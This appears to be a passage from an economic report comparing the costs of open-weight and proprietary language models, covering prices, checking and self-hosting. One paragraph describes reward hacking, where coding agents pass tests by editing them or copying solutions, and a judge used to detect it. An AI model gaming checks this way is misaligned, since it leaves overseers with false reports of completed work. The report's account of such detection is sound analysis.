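| OpenAI | 33% | whole company, 2025 (adjusted) |
| Z.ai | 18.9% | API, 2025 |
| Z.ai | 24.6% | API, first half of 2026 |
| MiniMax | 17.9% | whole company, first half of 2026 |
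| DeepSeek | 70–80% | API, V4 models (estimate) |

The OpenAI figure comes from *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, which puts the company's margin at 40% a year earlier and its 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion. The figure is a poor guide to what OpenAI makes on a token sold through its API, because most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. The Information, as cited by 张, put the yearly inference cost of those free users at $3.9 billion. If inference were OpenAI's only cost of sales, its revenue would have been about $12.5 billion, and its margin excluding the cost of free users would have been about 64%. This rough estimate is probably closer to the margin on paying customers.

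A seller with a 64% margin charges about twice as much as one with a 25% margin for a token that costs the same to produce. That difference in margins would account for a factor of about two in the gap on Vercel's gateway, leaving a factor of nearly four to come from other differences. For instance, customers may be buying larger proprietary models that cost more to run, or using proprietary models for work with more output and less cached text. DeepSeek's estimated margin is higher than OpenAI's, so its low prices come from very low production costs rather than a lower margin.

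Investors in the Chinese laboratories also help keep prices down. MiniMax spent 2.5 times its revenue on research in the first half of 2026, and Z.ai raised more than 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) by selling shares. Hosts then sell models whose training those investors funded. OpenAI also relies on investors, having lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, so open-weight and proprietary prices may both be too low to last.

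### Open weights at higher prices

DeepSeek R1 did much to give open-weight models their reputation for being cheap. When it came out in January 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview, its closest rival at reasoning, cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, 27 times as much as R1. Even GPT-4o, which did not reason before answering, cost more than four times as much as R1.

Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 at $3 for input and $15 for output. Its output price was half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but two and a half times that of xAI's Grok 4.5, a proprietary model that scored only slightly lower. Taboga concludes that Moonshot priced K3 to match its near-frontier performance.

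Open weights lower the price of a model only when other companies have the chips and the permission to run it. Several things kept K3's price up. The model is more than four times the size of R1. Moonshot began selling access on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, so it set the price before anyone could undercut it. Demand then exceeded its capacity, and it had to pause new subscriptions, so it had little reason to cut prices. K3's licence also requires large hosts to negotiate terms before they can compete.

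The table gives list prices per million tokens. The July prices come from Taboga and the autumn prices from OpenAI's price list. Several of these models now have successors.

| Model | Kind | Input | Output | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | proprietary | $10.00 | $50.00 | autumn 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | proprietary | $10.00 | $50.00 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | proprietary | $5.00 | $30.00 | July 2026 |
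| Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | $5.00 | $25.00 | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | $3.00 | $15.00 | July 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | proprietary | $2.00 | $6.00 | July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | $1.40 | $4.40 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | proprietary | $0.10 | $0.50 | autumn 2026 |

The cheapest model in the table is proprietary, and so are the four most expensive. The discount on open-weight models also depends on the type of token. *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* puts the price of the open-weight GLM-5.1 about 70% below that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 for output tokens, but only about 50% below for input tokens. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so a model with a lower price per token can cost more per task.

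### How fast prices fall

Any price list goes out of date quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's measurements of the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The measurements use the cheapest model from any developer that could reach the score at each date. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year.

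In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Both models are proprietary, so even a customer who stayed with OpenAI would have got most of the benefit of falling prices.

Costs fall fastest when a level of ability is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until rivals catch up. The slowing decline may also explain why estimates differ so much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a decline of five- to tenfold a year. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* that Mozilla found a fall in the price of output at the level of GPT-4 (2023)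 from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. That is less than fourfold a year, but GPT-4's level is no longer new. Mozilla also measured the price of a token, while Epoch AI measured the cost of an answer, which falls further if newer models need fewer tokens.

Some of the price decline may not last. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* distinguishes technical progress, which could continue for a long time, from competition, which can lower prices only until they reach cost. Z.ai and MiniMax have gross margins of around 20%, so they have little room to cut prices further, though OpenAI probably has more.

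Mozilla credits open-weight models with much of the fall in prices, because Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models forced other sellers to respond in 2024. The same seems to have happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes both companies' decisions to Chinese competition. That is plausible, though better engineering would have made some cuts possible anyway. Business customers speaking at a September conference credited both open-source models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with keeping their costs under control, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

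The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading laboratories less than it seems, because the laboratories' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of ability. List prices support this for simple work such as sorting emails, where GPT-6 Luna is far cheaper than GLM-5.2.

Prices for the most capable proprietary models have fallen only slightly. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview in January 2025 and $50 for the far more capable GPT-6 Astra almost two years later. Open-weight developers therefore have the most room to undercut proprietary developers on difficult work, if their models can do it.

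## When does a cheaper token make a cheaper result?

The price per token is only one part of what finished work costs a customer. Models also use different numbers of tokens, succeed at different rates, and take different amounts of time, and someone has to find their mistakes. A model with cheaper tokens can therefore cost more overall, particularly when a person has to check its work.

### Cost per accepted result

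The cost per accepted result is all the money spent on attempts and checks, divided by the number of results good enough to use:

cost per accepted result = (model fee + checking cost) / success rate

The customer pays the model fee and the checking cost on every attempt, so dividing their sum by the success rate gives the average cost of a good result, including retries. If a model succeeds three times in four, the customer needs an average of 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 attempts per success.

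Suppose a proprietary model costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open-weight model costs $0.15 and succeeds 75% of the time. The cost per accepted result depends heavily on checking:

| Checking cost per attempt | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.11 | $0.20 |
| $4.10 | $5.67 | $5.67 |
| $5.00 | $6.67 | $6.87 |
| $20.00 | $23.33 | $26.87 |

If checking is free, the open-weight model costs less than a fifth as much. If each check costs $5, it is slightly more expensive, because each good result takes 1.33 checks instead of 1.11. The two models cost the same when (1.00 + c) / 0.90 = (0.15 + c) / 0.75, where c is the cost of a check. This gives a break-even cost of $4.10, which pays for about five minutes of work at $50 an hour.

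The proprietary model costs 85 cents more per attempt and fails 15 fewer times in every 100 attempts, so the customer pays an extra $5.67 for each failure avoided. The proprietary model is worth its price if a failure costs the customer more than that.

The difference in success rates matters as much as the difference in fees. If the open-weight model succeeded 85% of the time, the break-even checking cost would rise from $4.10 to $14.30. If it succeeded as often as the proprietary model, it would be cheaper however much the checks cost. The difference in success rates varies a lot between kinds of work. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 answered 91% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But GLM-5.2 completed 39% of a set of difficult hacking challenges,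 against 71% for GPT-5.5.

Checking code is often cheap because a computer can run tests on it. Latitude's *I added an open weights model to my coding benchmark* describes an earlier trial of five proprietary models on 410 coding tasks. When the models had tests to run, all five fixed every bug, and they differed mainly in cost and speed. When they had to diagnose one bug without tests, both GPT-5.6 models solved it every time, and the Claude models mostly failed. Latitude is a software vendor and ran the trial itself, but the result makes sense because a weaker model with good tests can find its own mistakes and try again.

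### When retries and checks fail

The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, and that the checker is always right. But a model that fails because it lacks the knowledge it needs will probably fail again.

In the extreme case where the open-weight model always solves the same 75% of tasks and never solves the rest, retrying is useless. With $5 checks, a customer who stops after one attempt still pays $6.87 per good result, but a quarter of the tasks remain unsolved. If a person has to finish those at $50 each, 100 tasks cost $1,765 with the open-weight model ($515 for attempts and checks, $1,250 for the unsolved tasks) and $1,100 with the proprietary model.

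Checkers also miss some failures. Suppose they miss one in ten, and each missed failure costs the company $100. This adds an average of $1.00 to each proprietary attempt and $2.50 to each open-weight one. If each check costs $5, a good result then costs $7.78 with the proprietary model and $10.20 with the open-weight one.

Automatic tests are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which an agent passes the test without doing the work, for example by editing the test or copying a published solution. In one of its benchmarks, Artificial Analysis has an AI judge read the full record of every attempt that passes the tests and gives cheating attempts a score of zero, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. A company that relies on tests alone saves the cost of such a review but may accept solutions that passed by cheating.

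### Return on investment

Return on investment is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. Suppose each success is worth $20, the customer makes one attempt per task, and nobody checks the results. With the same two models, the average task comes to:

| | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Value of results | $18.00 | $15.00 |
| Model fee | $1.00 | $0.15 |
| Net gain | $17.00 | $14.85 |
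| Return on investment | 17 times the cost | 99 times the cost |

The open-weight model has almost six times the return, but the proprietary model makes more money. The proprietary model is the better choice if the customer would run out of tasks before money, and the open-weight model is better if money would run out first.

A firm with 1,000 tasks and enough money to run them all on either model should compare the net gains. It would make $17,000 with the proprietary model and $14,850 with the open-weight one, because the extra $850 in fees buys another $3,000 worth of results. But a firm with a $150 budget and unlimited tasks should look at the return on investment. It could afford 150 proprietary attempts, for a net gain of $2,550, or 1,000 open-weight attempts, for a net gain of $14,850.

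Most business work is closer to the first case, because cheaper tokens do not give a company more refund requests to handle or software bugs to fix. The model fee in this example is also small compared with the value of the work, so a very high return on investment mostly reflects a very low cost.

Cheap models make some new work worthwhile. If a success is worth 50 cents, the proprietary model loses 55 cents per task on average, while the open-weight model gains about 22 cents. The open-weight model makes more money whenever a success is worth less than $5.67.

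The proprietary model's advantage in the $20 example also depends on allowing only one attempt per task. If the firm can check results for free and retry until it gets a good one, it makes $19.80 per task with the open-weight model and $18.89 with the proprietary one. A single attempt is realistic for a reply that goes straight to a customer, but less so for code that has to pass tests before anyone uses it.

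Vercel concludes from its July data that buyers on its gateway first decide how capable a model a task requires, then choose among models at that level by price. That is sensible if failures are expensive.

### What checking does to the cost of a medical answer

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 cancer treatment decisions, 1,586 from American treatment guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. A fixed program scored the answers, and two oncologists who reviewed a sample agreed with 93% of its scores. Zhang and colleagues ran all nine models through OpenRouter and recorded the cost of each full run.

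The table shows six of the models. The last column is the cost of the run divided by 2,005 and then by the share of guideline questions answered correctly. This assumes that guideline questions and case questions cost about the same.

| Model | Kind | Cost of the run | Guideline questions correct | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | open-weight | $2.07 | 32.2% | 0.3 cents |
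| GLM-5.1 | open-weight | $3.73 | 32.5% | 0.6 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | $10.29 | 27.7% | 1.9 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | proprietary | $16.03 | 15.8% | 5.1 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | proprietary | $20.68 | 37.2% | 2.8 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | $38.60 | 30.2% | 6.4 cents |

Lower token prices don't always make a run cheaper. DeepSeek V4 Pro's run cost five times as much as GLM-5's, even though its tokens were cheaper, at $0.44 against $0.72 per million for input and $0.87 against $2.30 for output. Both models received the same questions, so DeepSeek must have generated at least 13 times as many output tokens.

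Nobody should use a model's advice on cancer treatment without checking it, and the cost of checking can make the more expensive model cheaper per correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost ten times as much as GLM-5 and answered only five more questions in every hundred correctly, so GLM-5 is the better value if checking is left out. Zhang and colleagues allowed about two minutes for an oncologist to review one scored answer with the correct answer at hand, which costs $5 at $150 an hour. With that included, the cost per correct answer is $13.47 for Sonnet 4.6 and $15.53 for GLM-5.

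The break-even checking cost for these two models is only 6 cents, or less than two seconds of the oncologist's time. Once a professional has to read the answers, almost any real difference in accuracy matters more than the fees. But GPT-5.5 cost almost 19 times as much as GLM-5 and did no better, so no amount of checking would make it the cheaper choice here. When models are wrong most of the time, a doctor who has to check every answer may do better to decide without them.

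The study also shows that retries can be far from independent. All nine models failed on the same 42% of the decisions, and on the same 36% of the guideline questions. If their failures had been independent, at their measured rates, all nine would have failed on only about 4% of the guideline questions. Switching to a different model after a failure did help at first. Sonnet 4.6 alone solved 34% of all the decisions, and adding MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-5.5 raised that to 51%. The other six models together added only 7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not test repeated attempts by the same model, but those would probably have even more mistakes in common.

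Some mistakes are also much worse than others. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended action or treatment prematurely on about 21% of the guideline questions, compared with 4–8% for the other seven models. GPT-5.5's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from GLM-5's, but its mistakes would be more dangerous if a reviewer missed them. In 6% of the colorectal cases, the highest rate of the nine models, Sonnet 4.6 recommended a drug that the reference answer ruled out. A hospital comparing the models would have to include the cost of such errors, which could easily exceed the difference of a few dollars between Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.

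### Kimi K3's tokens and turns

Kimi K3 wrote about twice as many output tokens as the median model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a set of tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Taboga compares what it cost to run the whole set and how fast each model wrote:

| Model | Kind | Cost of the whole set | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | proprietary | $5,631 | 73 |
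| Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | proprietary | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | proprietary | $640 | 52 |

K3's tokens cost 30% as much as Fable 5's, but running the tests on K3 cost 43% as much. K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its total cost was 71% as high. K3 was still the cheapest of the four strongest models in the table, but also the slowest. A customer who could accept a somewhat lower score would have paid less than a third as much for GLM-5.2 or the proprietary Grok 4.5.

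Speed varies with the host and the load, so one measurement is not enough. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach describes using the model in Anthropic's coding software in July. It felt very slow at first, even though Artificial Analysis had just measured it at about 62 tokens per second, nearly twice the speed in Taboga's table.

K3 lost its price advantage over Opus 4.8 on longer work. AA-Briefcase tests models on office projects that require searching through many files and producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos. K3's tokens cost 40% less than Opus 4.8's, but K3 cost more per task on this test, an average of $10.57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

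The 120,000 output tokens that K3 wrote per task cost $1.80 at its list price. Almost all of the remaining $8.77 must have paid for input. K3 took 83 turns per task, against 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and each turn sent the whole session again.

K3 may still have been better value than Opus 4.8 because its results were much better, and only Fable 5 scored higher on the test. But an average K3 task took 56 minutes, about two and a half times as long as with Fable 5. If an employee earning $60 an hour had to wait for the result, the extra 34 minutes would cost $34 in wages, over three times the model fee. The delay may cost nothing if the agent runs overnight.

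### Cost per task

Token prices are a poor guide to what a result costs, so Artificial Analysis now publishes the average cost of a task. In mid-July 2026, a task from its Intelligence Index cost $0.94 with K3, $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.80 with Opus 4.8 and $0.32 with GLM-5.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These figures can change quickly, and sources differ. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives $0.47 for GLM-5.2.

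Some open-weight models are much cheaper than any of these. In a chart that Willison reproduces, an updated version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 50 on the index at about 3 cents a task, which is seven points below K3 for about a thirtieth of the cost. Several other open-weight models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much as V4 Flash, so choosing well among open-weight models can save more than switching from a proprietary one.

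The cost of a task also depends on the test. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points at $0.68 per task, level with K3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* page lists the same model at 32 points and $5.01 per task. A company should compare only figures from the same version, and preferably run the models on a sample of its own work.

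GLM-5.3's run on the later version used 10.3 billion input tokens and 135 million output tokens, a ratio of 76 to one. At list prices, the output cost about $594. The input would have cost about $2,700 if all of it had come from the cache and $14,400 if none had. For this kind of work, the price of cached input and the share of input that comes from the cache affect the total cost far more than the output price does.

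The share of input read from cache can differ between providers of the same model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* explains that some providers spread repeated requests over several machines that do not share a cache, so the customer pays the full input price more often. A provider with a slightly higher list price can be cheaper if it reads more of the session from cache.

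Customers can also save money by accepting a longer wait. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.58 per task, compared with $5.01 for GLM-5.3, and scored 28, four points lower, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*. But it took 43 minutes per task, while the larger model took 25.

### Comparisons at equal performance

Many price comparisons are between a strong proprietary model and a weaker open-weight one. CAISI tried to avoid this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, by excluding American models that performed significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, which turned out to be close to DeepSeek in overall ability.

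DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, about a fifth as much for cached input, and 23% less for output, so the price lists did not show which model would be cheaper. CAISI compared the two models' costs on questions that both answered correctly. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

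This method isolates the cost of a correct answer but leaves out what customers pay for failed attempts, which matters if one model fails more often than another. The selection also excluded expensive American models that might have needed far fewer tokens, so the result does not show that DeepSeek was cheaper than every American model of similar ability.

The result was also soon out of date. CAISI used prices of $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. Zhang and colleagues paid a quarter of those prices for the same model in their May run, and The Next Web reports in *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* that DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent. At the lower prices, DeepSeek would probably have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks.

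CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had reached the opposite conclusion in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The announcement quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", so the agency had some political reason to favour American models. But CAISI reversed its finding under the same administration, which suggests that the reversal came mainly from changes in the models and their prices.

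### Expensive tokens, fewer of them

Proprietary developers can lower the cost of a result without lowering the price of a token. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest effort setting, it cost only about 60% more per task on the Intelligence Index because it used fewer tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra also matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable, while generating about a third as many tokens. At Astra's lowest effort setting, a task cost $0.82, so a customer for whom that setting is good enough can cut the bill by three quarters without changing models.

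On coding tasks, Astra used a third of Sol's tokens and cost about 15% more, at $7.09 per task. Artificial Analysis averages these costs over all attempts, including failures. Dividing them by the success rate gives a rough cost per success:

| Model | Cost per task | Coding score | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $6.20 | 55% | about $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7.09 | 62% | about $11 |
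| Claude Fable 5.1 | about $12 | 62% | about $19 |

Sol and Astra cost practically the same per success, despite the difference in token price. But Artificial Analysis points out that these costs leave out engineering and supervision. If a programmer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each attempt, the cost per success rises to about $29 for Sol and $28 for Astra. Review adds less to Astra's cost per success because Astra fails less often.

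An open-weight model has to compete with this kind of saving as well as with list prices, and some do. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index in September, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai were on the frontier of score against cost per task, where no other model scored higher for less money. Z.ai's tokens were much cheaper than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but its models also scored lower, so whether they gave customers a cheaper result depended on what the additional failures cost those customers.

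## When does self-hosting pay?

A company that runs an open-weight model itself pays almost the same amount every month, however many tokens it uses. Self-hosting can cost much less than using an expensive proprietary model if the machines are kept busy. It rarely costs less than paying a host to run the same open-weight model.

### What a year costs

Machines are usually one of the two largest costs. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) puts the rent of an Nvidia B200 chip at $3.70 to $5.90 an hour in June and July 2026. GLM-5.2 needs at least four of these chips, even when compressed to about 4.5 bits per weight. Renting four for a year costs $130,000 to $207,000.

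An owner also pays for power, which rent normally includes. Peng and colleagues, who work for the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, estimate that four chips and their share of the server draw about 6 kilowatts. With cooling, the electricity costs about $10,600 a year at Taiwanese rates.

The other large cost is staff. Engineers have to install and update the serving software, watch for failures and answer alarms at night. They also have to control access, because a shared server holds data from several departments in the same memory. Peng and colleagues put the cost of one such engineer in Taiwan at $37,500 a year. Two in the United States could easily cost $300,000 a year.

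Companies also need spare capacity for busy hours and breakdowns, and new hardware when new models are too large for the old. In *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), aistack, a benchmarking project of the Belgian research institute imec, ran GLM-5.2 on a server with eight B200 chips. Kimi K3, released weeks later, nearly filled that server's memory, leaving no room for users' sessions. aistack had to move to eight newer B300 chips, which cost about 20% more. A company that had bought the first server for GLM-5.2 would have had to skip K3 or buy another server.

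Old chips keep some of their value. According to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, the monthly rent for an A100, a chip from 2020, is 80% as high on a five-year contract as on a one-month contract. For the much newer B200, the figure is 54%. These are estimates by Ornn's analysts, not prices from actual deals, and Ornn sells data on chip prices.

### A worked break-even

Take the server from the earlier example, which costs $20 an hour and can produce 10,000 tokens a second. A year's rent is $175,200. With $300,000 for staff, the total is $475,200, and the server can produce 315 billion tokens in that time. The company breaks even when the same tokens would have cost as much elsewhere:

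break-even tokens = yearly cost of self-hosting / price per token elsewhere

| Price elsewhere, per million tokens | Break-even volume per year | Utilisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 48 billion | 15% |
| $5.00 | 95 billion | 30% |
| $2.00 | 238 billion | 75% |
| $1.00 | 475 billion | impossible (151%) |
| $0.50 | 950 billion | impossible (301%) |

Whether self-hosting pays depends on what the company would otherwise buy. If the alternative is a proprietary API at $5 per million tokens, self-hosting pays once utilisation reaches 30%. With the same server and staff, it never pays against a host that sells the same open-weight model at $0.50, because the hardware alone costs $0.56 per million tokens at full load.

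If the same team could look after ten servers, the full-load cost would fall from $1.51 to $0.65 per million tokens, which is still more than the host charges. To beat the host's price, the company would need cheaper machines or more tokens from each machine, and hosts already work on both full time.

Some organisations save money by self-hosting. *Thomson* (2026), a report on an in-house system for training and serving models, gives a 19.7% saving from self-hosting GLM-5.2 compared with using outside hosts. If that figure excludes staff costs, a team costing $300,000 a year would cancel out the saving unless the outside hosting bill was above about $1.5 million a year.

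The $0.56 is an example, and smaller models cost less. Ornn calculated the rent per million output tokens for two of them, Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, on four kinds of chip. The rent was $0.12 to $0.35 at full load and $0.29 to $0.98 in a more realistic case with spare capacity.

The price of buying tokens from an outside provider also has to be averaged over new input, cached input and output. Peng and colleagues measured a developer's use of Claude Opus, which lists at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Because 99.3% of the input came from the cache, the developer paid an average of $0.57 per million tokens. At that price the example server could not break even. But caching reduces the work for a self-hosted server too, so a fair test has to run the same job on the server and with the outside provider.

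### Idle hours

A server that is full throughout a 40-hour working week and idle otherwise reaches only 24% utilisation, short of 30%. aistack cites measurements of 15–22% for servers that run companies' internal developer tools, and gives 25–35% as about the best that a well-run one achieves. At 20%, the example server's tokens cost $7.53 per million. Agents that work overnight can raise utilisation if the company has enough work that can wait.

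If the company rents a second server so that one breakdown does not stop all work, its yearly cost rises to $650,400. It then has to process 130 billion tokens a year, instead of 95 billion, to break even with the $5 API.

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how much light traffic raises the cost per output token. Patil sent requests of 512 input and 256 output tokens to several models on rented H100 chips, at rates from one to 200 a second. Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second, but $0.87 at 25 a second on the same hardware.

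One request a second is more traffic than many companies have. The firm in the first section gets 100,000 emails a month, an average of one every 26 seconds. One H100 at the price Patil used would cost the firm about $5,100 a month, while sorting the emails with GPT-6 Luna would cost $7.50 a month.

Idle time also raises the cost of a finished task. aistack gave 64 coding tasks to several models, and GLM-5.2 solved 62.5%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. With sixteen sessions running at once, the median task took 26 minutes, so the server could finish about 37 an hour. At $4 per chip-hour, each task costs roughly $0.87 if the server is always full and $4.33 at 20% utilisation. aistack's answer to whether companies should buy their own chips is "Probably not to save money".

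### Published break-even studies

Some published results look much better for self-hosting. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long it would take to recover the hardware cost of running each of nine open-weight models in place of a proprietary API.

| Size of model (parameters) | Chips | Price of chips | Payback |
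|---|---|---|---|
| 24–32 billion | one RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 0.3–3 months |
| 70–120 billion | one or two A100s | $15,000–30,000 | 2–34 months |
| 235 billion–1 trillion | four to sixteen A100s | $60,000–240,000 | 4–69 months |

Payback was fastest against Claude 4 Opus, which then cost $75 per million output tokens, and slowest against GPT-5, which cost $10.

Pan and colleagues count only the cost of the chips and their electricity. In their slowest case, sixteen A100s running Kimi K2 replace GPT-5 tokens worth about $3,590 a month. An engineer who earns $150,000 a year costs $12,500 a month, so a third of that engineer's time would turn the saving into a loss.

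They also assume that the chips run at full capacity for eight hours a day, twenty days a month. Patil rightly criticises this assumption. A company that uses only a quarter of that capacity would take about four times as long to recover its investment. Their formula also counts two thirds of tokens as output, which overstates the API's cost for a company whose models process mostly input.

The study compares self-hosting only with proprietary models. If a host sold Kimi K2 at an average of $2 per million tokens, the sixteen chips would take 23 years to pay for themselves, even at the study's full output and with no staff costs.

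The calculation also keeps API prices constant. If the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of f every year, and the company saves a certain amount in the first month, then its savings over all future time add up to:

total savings = first month's saving × 12 / ln(f)

If prices halve every year, total savings come to about 17 months' worth at the starting rate, so hardware with a longer payback never recovers its cost. If prices fall thirteenfold a year, as Epoch AI measured, the total is less than five months' worth. This is a harsh test, because the most capable proprietary models have become cheaper much more slowly, and the owner of a server can load better open-weight models onto it as they come out. But in almost any realistic case, hardware with a payback of 69 months would not recover its cost.

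*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (October 2026) compares self-hosting with cheaper alternatives and reaches the opposite result. Against an API at $0.60 per million tokens, one rented chip would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month to break even. In the test it produced about 288 million at 70% utilisation, less than a twelfth of that. This result is probably too pessimistic. The chip's speed works out at about 157 tokens a second, while DeepSeek averaged more than ten times as many from each chip generating answers, so the test probably batched few requests together.

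### A month at Pegatron

Peng and colleagues worked from actual bills. One Pegatron developer (Peng) used Claude Opus through the API for 28 days, then GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 on four of the company's own B200s for another 28 days. The developer wrote about as much code in each period but had to make 275 repairs with GLM and 113 with Claude. Peng and colleagues price each repair at 15 minutes of work at $35 an hour.

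| Cost over 28 days | Claude API | GLM, shared chips | GLM, reserved chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| API fees or hardware | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, staff and space | none | $893 | $893 |
| Repairs | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

The last two columns are for the same hardware and model. Self-hosting was 40% cheaper if the developer paid for 160 hours of the chips' time and colleagues paid for the rest, but 44% more expensive if one developer paid for all 672 hours. It no longer saves money once the developer's share passes 405 hours. The 160-hour share may be too low, since the agents ran day and night. The staff cost of $30 is also low, because about a hundred developers share one engineer.

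The study has other weaknesses. It covers one person, who knew what the study was testing and did different work in the two periods. Claude also processed 17 times as many tokens as GLM, so part of its higher bill may come from the coding software around the model.

Peng and colleagues did not compare the cost of running GLM on their chips with the cost of using a host. At Z.ai's list prices, the tokens GLM processed would have cost about $396, assuming the same share was cached, or about $1,280 with no caching. Including repairs, the total would have been at most $3,700, compared with $5,859 for shared chips. Pegatron could have got most of its saving over Claude by switching to GLM, and could have saved more by paying a host to run it.

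### Small models on laptops and local servers

Small models look almost free because they don't need a data centre and often don't need new hardware. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines posts up to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens had cost $20 in electricity, whereas the cheapest API would have charged $400.

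The $20 leaves out the computer, the member's time and any difference in quality. If the member had bought a $2,000 graphics card for the job, the $380 saving would have covered less than a fifth of its price, and the card would have had to process about 42 billion tokens to pay for itself. The job must also have suited the hardware unusually well. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, $20 would run a card like the RTX 5090 for about 290 hours, so it would have had to process around 7,700 tokens a second. That is plausible for a small model working through a large batch of text, but not for one person chatting. Another member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to beat OpenAI's prices.

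For light use, the purchase price matters far more than the electricity. *Running LLMs locally vs paying for an API* puts the monthly cost of generating 500,000 tokens a day with an 8-billion-parameter model at $8.60 for electricity and $50 for hardware depreciation. Together, that is nearly $4 per million tokens, while GPT-6 Luna charges $0.50 per million output tokens.

In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested four models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on gaming cards. They found that electricity cost $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, and that the hardware would pay for itself in less than four months at a business that processes 30 million tokens a day. Few small businesses process that many. At 1 million a day, a four-month payback becomes ten years, and a $2,000 card that lasts two years costs $2.74 per million tokens before electricity.

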